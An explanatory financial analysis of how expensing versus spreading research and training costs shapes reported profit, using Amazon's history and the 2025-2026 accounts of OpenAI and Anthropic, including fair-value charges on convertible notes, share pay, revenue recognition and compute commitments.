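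One argument for recording an asset is consistency. If Amazon buys a company for its software, much of the price becomes an asset, but if its own engineers write something similar, most of the cost can be an immediate expense. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor quoted in Columbia Business School's *Valuing intangible capital trillion dollar tech giants*, argues that for companies like Amazon "financial statements have become increasingly irrelevant". Starica writes in *Accounting for investments* that between 30% and 40% of US listed companies now report losses, and lists the immediate expensing of such investment as one cause alongside real distress. International rules require companies to expense research but to record development costs as an asset once a project meets certain criteria.

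CFA Institute's *Investor perspectives intangible assets*, a survey of its members, found support for recording assets that companies create themselves, but many respondents feared abuse if managers could choose which costs to include. Managers would also have to estimate how long each asset lasts, which is difficult even for equipment. Amazon raised the estimated life of its servers from five to six years in 2024, then cut the estimate for some servers and networking equipment to five years in 2025 because AI was making technology change faster. The second change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation and amortisation for 2025, according to the company's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*.

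### What spreading does to a growing company's profit

Suppose a company spends 100, 150 and 225 on research in three successive years, and each year's research lasts three years. If it spreads the cost, it charges a third of each year's spending in that year and in each of the next two. In the third year it charges a third of the combined spending of 475, or about 158. Under the present rule it would charge the full 225, so spreading the cost raises that year's profit by about 67.

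The same reasoning gives a general formula. Call this year's spending S, its yearly growth rate g and the life of the research n years. Last year's spending was S ÷ (1 + g), the year before's was S ÷ (1 + g)², and so on back. The company charges 1/n of each of the last n years' spending:

charge = S × (1/n) × the sum of (1 + g)^−k, for k from 0 to n − 1

In the example, g is 50% and n is 3, so the sum is 1 + 0.667 + 0.444, or 2.111. A third of that is 0.704, and multiplying by 225 gives a charge of 158. The next table gives the charge as a percentage of the current year's spending.

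| Yearly growth in spending | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 3 years | Lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 100 | 84 | 72 |
| 50% | 100 | 70 | 52 |
| 100% | 100 | 58 | 39 |

If the asset lasts only a year, the sum has a single term, 1, so the charge equals the spending. The charge also equals the spending if spending does not grow, because each of the n terms is then 1 and their sum divided by n is 1.

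The gap closes gradually after spending stops growing. If the company keeps spending 225 a year and spreading the cost, it charges 200 in the fourth year and 225 in the fifth. If it then cuts spending to 100, it charges 183 in the sixth year, so that year's profit is lower than if it had expensed the 100 immediately. Immediate expensing therefore understates profit while spending grows and overstates it when spending falls.

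Spreading research spending over three years also adds an asset on which investors need a return. At the start of the third year, the company would have 133 of research on its books, which is two thirds of the 150 spent in the second year plus a third of the 100 spent in the first. A 12% charge on that is 16, so economic profit rises by 51 instead of 67.

The accounting method doesn't change a project's total economic profit over its whole life, once each year's figure is converted to its present value. The next table shows $100 of research that brings in $60 in each of the next two years, at a 12% cost of capital.

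| Dollars | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expensed at once** | | | | |
| Economic profit | −100 | 60 | 60 | 1.40 |
| **Spread over years 1 and 2** | | | | |
| Profit before the capital charge | 0 | 10 | 10 | |
| Charge for capital | 0 | −12 | −6 | |
| Economic profit | 0 | −2 | 4 | 1.40 |

The project is worth $1.40 under both methods, although its reported profit adds up to $20. Accounting rules can change when a loss is reported, but not the project's value.

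### Amazon's accounts with the cost spread out

Amazon's technology and content costs suit this test because they rose from $160 million in 1999 to $9.3 billion in 2014. The table shows operating income recalculated as if Amazon had spread all of these costs over two or three years. The 2011 figure, needed for the 2012 and 2013 calculations, is derived from the 57% growth Amazon reported for 2012.

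| Operating income, millions of dollars | As reported | Spread over 2 years | Spread over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −864 | −809 | – |
| 2001 | −412 | −426 | −394 |
| 2012 | 676 | about 1,500 | – |
| 2013 | 745 | 1,746 | about 2,630 |
| 2014 | 178 | 1,533 | 2,652 |

Amazon's early losses hardly change if its technology spending is spread over several years. Spreading it over three years would have reduced the 2000 loss by only $126 million, even if Amazon had spent nothing on technology in 1998. Spreading it over two years makes the 2001 loss slightly bigger, because Amazon cut its technology spending that year. Spreading marketing costs would have made little difference either, because they rose by only $4 million in 2000. The losses came mainly from costs that this accounting change does not affect, such as running warehouses and overpaying for other companies.

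Reported operating income fell by 76% in 2014, but with a three-year life it would have been roughly level at about 3% of sales. Amazon would have looked like an ordinary retailer with a thin margin instead of a company that barely broke even.

That result overstates profit, because part of the category was running costs and Amazon had already spread some of its software costs over several years. If only half of the category had lasting value, spreading that half over three years would give operating income of about $1.7 billion in 2013 and $1.4 billion in 2014, so profit would still have fallen.

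The restated accounts would also need a larger charge for capital. Spreading the whole category over three years would have given Amazon an extra asset of $5.9 billion at the start of 2014. At a 12% required return, investors would have wanted about $710 million on that asset, more than a quarter of the $2.5 billion that spreading added to profit.

Share pay was another cost that Amazon recorded early. When it promised an employee shares that would vest in equal parts over four years, it counted more than half of their cost in the first year. The method is logical because the first quarter of the shares is earned entirely in that year, but it lowers reported profit when a company is hiring quickly. Amazon's technology and content expense included $804 million of share pay in 2014.

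### Evidence on how much of the spending lasts

Accounting researchers have tried to identify which company spending still brings in money years later. Lev and Sougiannis (1996) related operating earnings to research spending in earlier years, then restated companies' accounts as if research were an asset. According to Kothari and colleagues, the restated figures matched share prices more closely than the published ones. A 1998 study by Chambers, Jennings and Thompson found that a dollar of research recorded as an asset was reflected in share prices about as much as a dollar of buildings and equipment.

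Investors therefore seem to treat research as an asset already, which weakens the argument that the accounts need to do so for them. But *Value of Internally Generated Intangible Capital*, by Iqbal, Rajgopal and colleagues, cites other research that found even professional investors misprice companies that spend heavily on research, training and brands.

*Intangible capital and the investment-q relation* (Peters and Taylor, 2016) tested the idea on companies' investment decisions. Tobin's q compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. In theory a company should invest more when q is high, because investors value new assets at more than they cost. Peters and Taylor counted past research spending as an asset, along with 30% of spending on other overheads such as marketing, training and administration. Their version of q explained spending on these intangible assets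 about as well as spending on physical ones, and it explained total spending on both even better. They tried every share from zero to 100% and chose 30% because it fitted best, so the figure is an average across very different companies.

Enache and Srivastava (2018), in *Should Intangible Investments Be Reported Separately or Commingled with Operating Expenses?*, estimated the share of overheads that was investment in each industry. They treated overheads that moved with current sales as running costs and the rest as investment. Separating the two improved predictions of later earnings and share returns. They acknowledge a weakness in this method, which is that it also counts waste and managers' vanity projects as investment when these are unrelated to current sales.

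Iqbal and colleagues tried to exclude wasted spending by relating each industry's spending to its later sales. They tested useful lives of up to seven years for research and up to five for other overheads, and kept the best fit for each industry.

| Industry | Share of research that was investment |
|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 92% |
| Medical equipment | 89% |
| Computers | 74% |

The benefits of research lasted 5.1 years on average, and those of other overheads 2.7 years. For research, the figure ranged from seven years in pharmaceuticals to zero in recreation, where research had no measurable link with later sales. In most industries less than half of other overheads counted as investment, and in transport the share was below 5%. Adding these assets increased the book value of shareholders' equity by between 2% and 112%, depending on the industry. The new values predicted share returns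 and later investment better than either the published values or Peters and Taylor's method, and they predicted bankruptcy better among manufacturers.

Research spending can be linked to later sales without causing them, because a company with a popular product may spend more on research and also sell more in later years. The method also needs several years of later sales, so for a new company it can only use the industry's past average.

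Ewens, Peters and Wang's *Measuring intangible capital market prices* estimates the value of intangible assets from prices instead of sales, using share prices and, separately, what buyers paid when companies were sold or failed. The estimates based on what buyers paid did better in the paper's tests than those from share prices or earlier methods. Iqbal and colleagues object that most companies are never sold or liquidated, and that buyers divide a purchase price between goodwill and other assets somewhat arbitrarily.

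### When nothing lasting comes of the spending

None of these averages can show that a particular company's spending created anything. If the research that cost 225 in the earlier example fails after a year, a company that spread the cost would have charged 75 and would have to write off the other 150. Its shareholders lose 225 under either method, but when the cost is spread, they learn about most of the loss a year later.

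Reported profit can differ from economic profit because accountants may record spending as an asset or an expense before anyone knows what it will be worth. Amazon recorded the goodwill on the companies it bought in 1999 as an asset and later wrote it down. It expensed most of its own engineers' work immediately, though that work proved to be worth far more.

Spreading costs over several years also raises profit most when spending grows fastest, whether or not the spending works. A company could double its research spending every year, never produce anything, and still spread each year's cost over five years. In a year when it spent $100 million, it would charge only about $39 million against profit and would list $122.5 million of research as an asset.

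## What do the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic show?

OpenAI had an operating loss of about $21 billion in 2025, with costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.1 billion. Anthropic came much closer to covering its costs in the first nine months of 2026, with an operating loss of $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. Net losses were far larger, at $60.4 billion for OpenAI in 2025 and about $104 billion for Anthropic over those nine months. Most of the difference came from a rise in the value of the companies' own convertible notes and similar instruments, which counts as a loss under GAAP.

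OpenAI's accounts are audited, but OpenAI did not publish them. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported the figures from documents Zitron had seen, and the Financial Times independently verified them. Anthropic published its accounts in its prospectus, but its 2026 figures are unaudited, as is usual for part-year figures.

### OpenAI's losses in 2024 and 2025

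The table shows OpenAI's results from revenue down to the loss that belongs to its own shareholders. Amounts marked "about" are differences between published figures, and some column totals are off by $0.01 billion because of rounding.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | −2.65 | −7.50 |
| Research and development | −7.81 | −19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | −1.11 | −5.73 |
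| Administration | −0.91 | −1.57 |
| **Operating loss** | **−8.78** | **−20.92** |
| Change in value of convertible interests and warrants | – | −41.55 |
| Interest and other items | about −0.06 | about 2.12 |
| **Net loss** | **−8.84** | **−60.35** |
| Part of the loss belonging to other owners | 3.74 | 21.82 |
| **Net loss attributable to OpenAI** | **−5.09** | **−38.53** |

The operating loss of $20.92 billion is the best guide to what it cost to run OpenAI in 2025. Cost of revenue is mainly the cost of serving customers, including the computing that answers their requests. After paying these costs, OpenAI kept 43 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 28 cents in 2024. But research and development alone cost $6 billion more than the year's revenue. Much of the research and development spending went on training new models, and whether training should count as an investment is a separate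 question.

OpenAI's net loss is $39 billion larger than its operating loss, mainly because of a $41.55 billion charge for a rise in the value of investors' rights to receive its shares. Some of these rights were convertible interests, which are similar to convertible notes, and others were warrants, which let the holder buy shares at a fixed price. OpenAI paid no cash as a result of this rise.

The difference between the $60.35 billion and $38.53 billion losses is the part that belongs to other owners. If Tern Lamps, the invented company, owned 60% of a shop it controlled, and the shop lost $100,000, Tern would include the whole $100,000 in its net loss. It would then show $40,000 as the other owners' part and $60,000 as its own. Companies with partly owned subsidiaries routinely show this split, and it removes no costs, though Zitron describes it as OpenAI "removing" costs and calls its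 meaning unclear in the 2024 accounts. The other owners were probably the investors and employees who held stakes in the for-profit business that OpenAI's non-profit parent controlled until the restructuring of 2025.

How fast OpenAI's losses grew depends on which figure is used. Zitron's headline compares the attributable losses, which grew 7.6-fold. The operating loss grew 2.4-fold while revenue grew 3.5-fold, so OpenAI's operating loss per dollar of revenue fell from $2.37 in 2024 to $1.60 in 2025. The operating loss still grew by $12 billion in a year, and investors had to cover the increase.

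Microsoft, which received about half of OpenAI's spending, was both its main computing supplier and one of its largest investors.

| Paid to Microsoft in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Research and development | 10.59 |
| Cost of revenue | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.53 |
| Administration | 0.04 |
| **Total** | **17.21** |

Two of OpenAI's investors were also customers. SoftBank paid it $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million, together 9% of its revenue. At the end of the year OpenAI had just over $50 billion in assets, nearly half of it in cash.

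OpenAI kept growing in 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, more than three quarters of its revenue for all of 2025. Its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out costs the company chose to exclude, was $10.9 billion, so it was still losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. If the adjustment removes share-based pay, as such adjustments usually do, the GAAP operating loss was larger.

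### How a rising valuation becomes a loss

Fair-value remeasurement means restating an asset or a debt at its current value and recording the change as a gain or a loss. If a company carries its convertible notes at fair value and its share price rises, the value of the notes rises too, and the company records the increase as a loss.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, including $10 billion it has just borrowed through notes that convert into 10% of its shares. If the company's value doubles to $200 billion, the notes are worth $20 billion.

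| Billions of dollars | Notes issued | Company doubles in value | Notes converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash received from noteholders so far | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Debt shown for the notes | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Loss recorded so far | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Share capital from the conversion | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total effect on shareholders' equity | 0 | −10 | 10 |

The company records a $10 billion loss in the year its value doubles, but pays out no cash. When the holders convert their notes, the $20 billion debt becomes share capital. Shareholders' equity ends up $10 billion higher than before the company issued the notes, which is the amount of cash it raised. The loss stays in the record of past results, but the company never has to pay it.

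The conversion still has a cost for the other shareholders. They now own 90% of a company worth $200 billion, so their stake is worth $180 billion. If the company had been able to wait and sell $10 billion of new shares at the higher value, they would have given up only 5% and kept $190 billion. The $10 billion difference equals the loss in the accounts. Even so, their stake has doubled from the $90 billion it was worth when the company issued the notes, and the company might not have grown without the money.

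Selling ordinary shares has the same effect on earlier shareholders but never produces such a loss. If the company had sold 10% of its shares for $10 billion at the start, its earlier shareholders would also have ended up with $180 billion, but its accounts would show no loss. The charge therefore depends heavily on the legal form a company used to raise money. It is also largest when the company's value rises most, and a fall in value would produce a gain.

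The value of real notes does not move exactly in line with the shares, because many notes convert at a discount to the price in a later funding round, and holders can usually demand repayment if the company does badly.

### Who records the gain

Like the noteholders in the example, who own something worth $20 billion that cost them $10 billion, Amazon has a stake in Anthropic worth more than it paid. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and the notes have been converting into non-voting preferred shares. In the first quarter of 2026 Amazon raised the value of its stakes in private companies by $12.3 billion, mostly because of its Anthropic preferred shares. The gain counted towards Amazon's net income, although Amazon had not sold any of the stakes.

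Cape Fear Advisors calls the investor's gain "the issuer's charge", which is broadly right over the life of a note, but the two entries need not fall in the same quarter. While Amazon held notes, it recorded most changes in their value directly in its balance sheet and included the gain in net income only when the notes converted. Anthropic records its loss while the notes are still a debt. After conversion, Amazon can still record gains if the preferred shares rise further, but Anthropic generally has no matching loss because it no longer owes a debt. Adding up Amazon's gains therefore does not give Anthropic's charges.

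Amazon's first quarterly profit also depended on revaluing a debt. The dollar value of its euro notes fell in late 2001, which gave the company an accounting gain but no cash. In both cases, the change is weak evidence of whether the company's customers pay enough to cover its costs.

Anthropic may record more charges of this kind. Amazon has also offered it a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. If Anthropic drew on the facility before a stock market listing, it would issue more convertible notes. After a listing it would issue ordinary shares instead, and a rise in their value would not create a loss.

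### Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion

Anthropic started selling its models in 2023 and had revenue of $41 million that year, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The table shows how it made a net loss of $80.7 billion on that $16.3 billion of revenue, using Rijo's figures and the breakdown of costs in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

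| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 |
| Computing and infrastructure | −8.95 |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | −3.17 |
| Staff | −3.15 |
| Other running costs | about −1.71 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.69** |
| Change in value of convertible notes and similar instruments | −72.39 |
| Non-cash charges on other financial instruments | −8.72 |
| Interest and other income, less other costs | about 1.05 |
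| **Net loss** | **−80.75** |

The $72.4 billion charge covers convertible notes, derivatives, and simple agreements for future equity, under which an investor pays now and receives shares at a later funding round. Most press reports mention only this charge. Subtracting it leaves a loss of $8.4 billion, but that is not the amount Anthropic lost by running its business.

Nearly all of that remainder comes from financing as well. Anthropic's cash flow statement contains another $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments, according to Franzen. Few of these charges can be running costs, because running costs other than computing, sales and staff came to only about $1.7 billion. The operating loss and the two sets of charges match the net loss if Anthropic also had about $1 billion of other income. This was most likely interest, because Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash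 and short-term investments at the end of June. An estimate of Anthropic's tax losses that starts from the $8.4 billion is therefore probably too high.

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the same six months, after using $1.5 billion a year earlier. The next table starts with the net loss and reverses the items that involved no cash.

| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
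|---|---|
| Net loss | −80.75 |
| Change in value of convertible notes and similar instruments | 72.39 |
| Non-cash charges on other financial instruments | 8.72 |
| Share pay | 2.2 |
| Non-cash charitable donations | about 0.1 |
| Depreciation, timing of payments and other items | about 1.3 |
| **Operating cash flow** | **3.93** |

Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to when customers pay it and when it pays its suppliers. Amazon benefited from the same kind of timing difference, which adds cash only while a company keeps growing.

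Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic has spent very little of what it raised, and the figures support this well. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion, so it had used about $9.4 billion since its founding, while its reported net losses for 2025 and the first half of 2026 alone came to $122.7 billion. He also concludes from the positive cash flow that Anthropic is profitable. That conclusion is too strong, because operating cash flow leaves out share-based pay and equipment purchases, and under GAAP the business made a small operating loss.

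### The third quarter

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its prospectus, reporting an operating loss after its first reported operating profit in the second quarter. The table combines figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) with adjusted margins that Nolan took from the filings. The first-quarter operating loss is the half-year loss plus the second-quarter profit.

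| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, millions of dollars | 4,731 | 11,555 | 16,956 |
| Operating result, millions of dollars | −1,667 | 974 | −567 |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Customers used the models more, but lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Running costs rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion.

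Anthropic gave two main reasons for the operating loss. It spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

The $5.0 billion is the full price of the short-notice capacity, and Anthropic would still have paid something for the same computing under a longer contract. If a longer contract had been 11% cheaper, Anthropic would have broken even, and if the saving had been 30%, it would have made an operating profit of about $930 million. Without the donation charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion even at the prices it paid.

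Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter came mostly from another rise in the value of the convertible notes. These were its latest quarterly results at the start of December 2026, as its fourth quarter ends on 31 December. The next results could include another large non-cash item. Some private companies give staff shares that become theirs only after a listing, and must then record years of accumulated share pay at once. If Anthropic has issued many shares on such terms, its operating loss could jump in the quarter it lists. The company warned in its October filing that "our losses will continue", Nolan reported.

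### What share pay does to the margins

Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, or 10% of revenue, excluding share-based pay and non-cash donations. Its GAAP operating margin for the same period was −4%.

| Percentage of revenue | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAAP operating margin | −4.3 | −3.3 |
| Share pay | 13.5 | about 6.5 |
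| Non-cash donations | about 0.7 | about 11.8 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 10 | 15 |

The third-quarter figure for share pay is the remainder after subtracting the other three, which implies about $1.1 billion. The GAAP margin was nearly the same in both periods, but most of the gap came from share pay in the first half and from donations in the third quarter.

Anthropic's share pay of $2.2 billion over six months averaged more than $400,000 for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. It probably made up about 70% of staff costs, so the adjusted figure leaves out most of what Anthropic pays its staff. If the shares have risen since Anthropic granted them, new staff will expect fewer shares worth the same amount, and existing staff have received much more than the accounts record.

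Share-based pay has fallen relative to revenue as Anthropic has grown. It was $286 million, or 25% of revenue, in the first half of 2025.

The donations are harder to classify. A company could end a matching programme more easily than it could stop paying its engineers, and the $2.0 billion may turn out to be unusual. But if Anthropic keeps the programme as a staff benefit, the cost resembles share pay. If the company donates its own shares, the other shareholders bear the cost.

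Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15% and OpenAI's adjusted loss of about 109% of revenue are only roughly comparable, because each company chooses what to leave out. Those choices can't explain the whole gap, however. Anthropic's GAAP operating loss was about 3 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI lost more than a dollar per dollar of revenue even on an adjusted basis, which should look better than GAAP.

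### Why the two revenues are not alike

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where cloud customers can buy its models together with other services. The cloud company collects the money and keeps a share. Anthropic can count either the full price the customer paid (gross revenue) or only the amount it receives (net revenue).

Suppose a customer pays $100 through a marketplace that keeps $20, and Anthropic spends $70 on providing the service.

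| Dollars | Counted gross | Counted net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 80 |
| Marketplace's share | −20 | – |
| Cost of the service | −70 | −70 |
| Profit | 10 | 10 |
| Profit margin | 10% | 12.5% |

Profit is the same whether a company counts revenue gross or net, but gross counting makes revenue larger and the margin smaller. Companies cannot choose freely between the two methods. Under GAAP, a company that controls the service before the customer receives it counts the full price as revenue, while one that only arranges for someone else to provide it counts just its fee. Amazon applies the same distinction when it counts only its fee on goods that outside sellers own.

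Anthropic counts its cloud marketplace sales gross, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). OpenAI has a different arrangement with Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers and passes on a share of the proceeds. OpenAI appears to count only that share, which would fit the modest $303 million that Microsoft paid it in 2025. However, Zitron's published figures do not include OpenAI's accounting policy. If the whole sum came from such sales and Microsoft passed on a fifth of the price, customers paid about $1.5 billion, and gross counting would have raised OpenAI's 2025 revenue by about 9%.

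If Anthropic's payments to marketplaces fall under sales, marketing and partnerships, which cost $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, net counting could have reduced its revenue for that period by at most 19%. The same reduction would have lowered its third-quarter revenue from $17.0 billion to about $13.7 billion, compared with about $10 billion for OpenAI, so net counting alone would have narrowed Anthropic's lead in that quarter but not removed it.

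Some of the revenue may not last, either. Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

### Commitments to buy computing capacity

As of the amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. That equals more than thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The payments run over roughly two decades, according to Rijo, but are uneven. One equipment lease requires $125.2 billion of rent over five years, or about $25 billion a year.

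Press reports from the week before gave much lower totals because the October version of the prospectus left the overall figure blank and reporters counted different contracts.

| Total, billions of dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|
| At least 269 | Computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Rijo |
| 417 | Future leases of computing and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* |
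| About 800 | All computing commitments, according to Mowshowitz |
| 895.4 | All purchase commitments and leases signed up to the amended filing, according to Rijo |

Almazora's headline figure of $518 billion is also a partial count. It can't simply be added to the $417 billion of leases, because the sum would be $935 billion, more than Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion. Some of the rise to $895.4 billion came from larger contracts, including an increase in the Google commitment from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. Anthropic's total is the best figure to use because it comes from the company and includes both leases and purchases.

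Any such total also depends on whether it includes the full value of contracts that a company can end early. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's prospectus that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The payments from December 2026 would total $37.5 billion if the contract ran to its end, but about $3.75 billion if Anthropic gave notice at the start of that month.

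In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. His figure came from a public statement and covers both agreements and plans, so it is not comparable with a total in a securities filing.

### Why the commitments are not yet expenses

A company records an expense when it uses a service, not when it signs a contract for it. If Anthropic signed a contract in 2026 for $6 billion of computing a year from 2028 to 2032, its expense from the contract would be zero in 2026 and 2027 and $6 billion in each of the next five years. Until 2028 the $30 billion would appear only in a note to the accounts. When a lease starts, the company also records the future rent as a debt and its right to use the equipment as an asset.

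Every profit and loss figure so far therefore leaves out much of the $895.4 billion. That is reasonable, because the figures also leave out the revenue that the future capacity should produce. But a reader who looks only at the nearly balanced third quarter would miss an obligation about fifty times that quarter's running costs.

Anthropic's customers have committed to much less spending than Anthropic has. Usage-based sales provided 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and many customers have no long-term contract, but Anthropic must often pay for computing capacity even if it does not use it. Franzen reports that missing some payments could also put Anthropic in default on other agreements. Kahn (2026) argues in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the commitments could sharply reduce its margins if demand slows.

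Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, which means that the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. In the third quarter, it had to rent expensive computing capacity at short notice because it had committed to too little. According to Nolan, Anthropic says its own dedicated infrastructure will let it replace this with cheaper long-term capacity. Long contracts lower the cost of each unit of computing if demand keeps growing, but raise it if demand falls, because Anthropic would have to spread the same payments over fewer sales.

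If Anthropic had to give up capacity it no longer needed, it would record the loss then, as Amazon did in 2001 for leases on buildings it had stopped using. Suppliers might agree to change a contract, but they would want something in return. Some have borrowed against the payments due under their contracts. One company bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and rents them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

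Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. Together these would cover less than a quarter of the $895.4 billion, so most of the money will have to come from customers or further borrowing and share sales.

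## Is training an AI model an investment of the kind Amazon made?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that an AI company can make a profit on every model it trains and still report a bigger loss each year, because it is already paying for the next, more expensive model. The arithmetic is right, but OpenAI's GPT-5 earned back only between a third and two fifths of its development cost in its four months as the company's main model. Anthropic did much better in 2026, when its revenue grew faster than its spending on computing. Training is an investment in that the company pays first and earns later, but a model can lose its lead within months, while a warehouse stays useful for decades.

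### The argument in Amodei's numbers

Amodei made the argument in August 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (profit and loss accounts) quotes it at length. In Amodei's example, a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion on a second model, which earns $2 billion in 2025. It spends $10 billion on a third model that year.

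The table adds a fourth year, on the assumption that the third model also earns twice its cost and that the next one costs no more than the third.

| Millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from last year's model | 0 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Training next year's model | −100 | −1,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| **Result for the year** | −100 | −800 | −8,000 | 10,000 |
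| Result if the company charged each model's cost in the year it sold | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The same money looks quite different when each model has its own account.

| Millions of dollars | Training cost | Revenue a year later | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained in 2023 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Model trained in 2024 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Model trained in 2025 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

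Amodei's invented company reports rising losses because it expenses training immediately, but its cash position is as bad as that of Bezos's invented machine company, which reported rising profits while it ran out of cash. By the end of 2025, Amodei's company has spent $11.1 billion on training and brought in $2.2 billion, leaving it $8.9 billion out of pocket even though both models it has sold made money. The third model must bring in $8.9 billion for the company to break even overall, and it would provide nine tenths of the profit from all three.

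Amodei described two ways the growth could end. Models might reach a size that nobody can exceed, which would leave "a large, very profitable business", as in the 2026 column. Or models might stop improving, in which case the company would have one bad year in which "we spent a lot of money and we didn't get anything for it". If the third model in the example earned nothing, the company would have lost $8.9 billion in total.

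The example leaves out the cost of running the models, as Amodei acknowledged. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. At a gross margin of 50%, a model must bring in revenue of twice its training cost to repay that cost. At the 43% in OpenAI's accounts for 2025, it would need 2.3 times its training cost, and at 30% it would need 3.3 times, before any spending on staff or marketing.

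The argument also assumes that a model earns money for long enough to cover its cost, that revenue grows as fast as training costs, and that the company can stop raising its spending without losing its customers.

### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made a detailed estimate for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) covers the period from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 to GPT-5.2's release on 11 December. Because OpenAI's costs and revenue were available only for the whole company, the estimate counts everything OpenAI sold in those four months, including older models. Epoch AI does business with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company reviewed the analysis.

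| GPT-5's four months | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Computing to serve users | −4.3 |
| **Gross profit** | **1.8** |
| Staff | −1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | −0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | −0.2 |
| **Result before research and development** | **about −0.1** |
| Research and development in the months before release | −5.3 |

Sevilla and colleagues estimated revenue from two reported figures. OpenAI passed $1 billion a month in July and was earning about $1.7 billion a month by December. For computing costs, they took the $8.8 billion implied by a reported 33% margin for the whole year and assigned GPT-5's period a share in proportion to its revenue. When they varied the uncertain inputs, the gross margin stayed between 25% and 45% in 90% of cases, while the margin after staff, marketing and administration ranged from −30% to 10%.

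For the staff figure, Sevilla and colleagues assumed that 40% of staff costs went to serving users and 60% to research, because OpenAI used about 40% of its computing to serve users. Most of the $1.2 billion was share pay. A different split would change the result before research costs but would matter much less for the full cost of the model, because staff costs not assigned to serving users would count as research instead.

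Failed experiments are harder to account for, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which of them helped GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that work on GPT-5 began after OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, and counted all the company's research spending between then and August, including failures and unrelated projects. They left out work on earlier reasoning models that probably helped GPT-5, and did not count the value of what OpenAI learned for later models.

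On these figures, GPT-5's gross profit covered about a third of the research cost. GPT-5.2's first three months as the main model brought the combined gross profit to about $4 billion, still less than the combined research cost, which Sevilla and colleagues put at more than $7 billion. They thought another three months of sales might be enough to break even.

They also left out Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20%, because they saw it as a way of dividing profits rather than a cost of running models. But OpenAI still has to pay it, and including it would cut the gross profit from $1.8 billion to about $0.6 billion.

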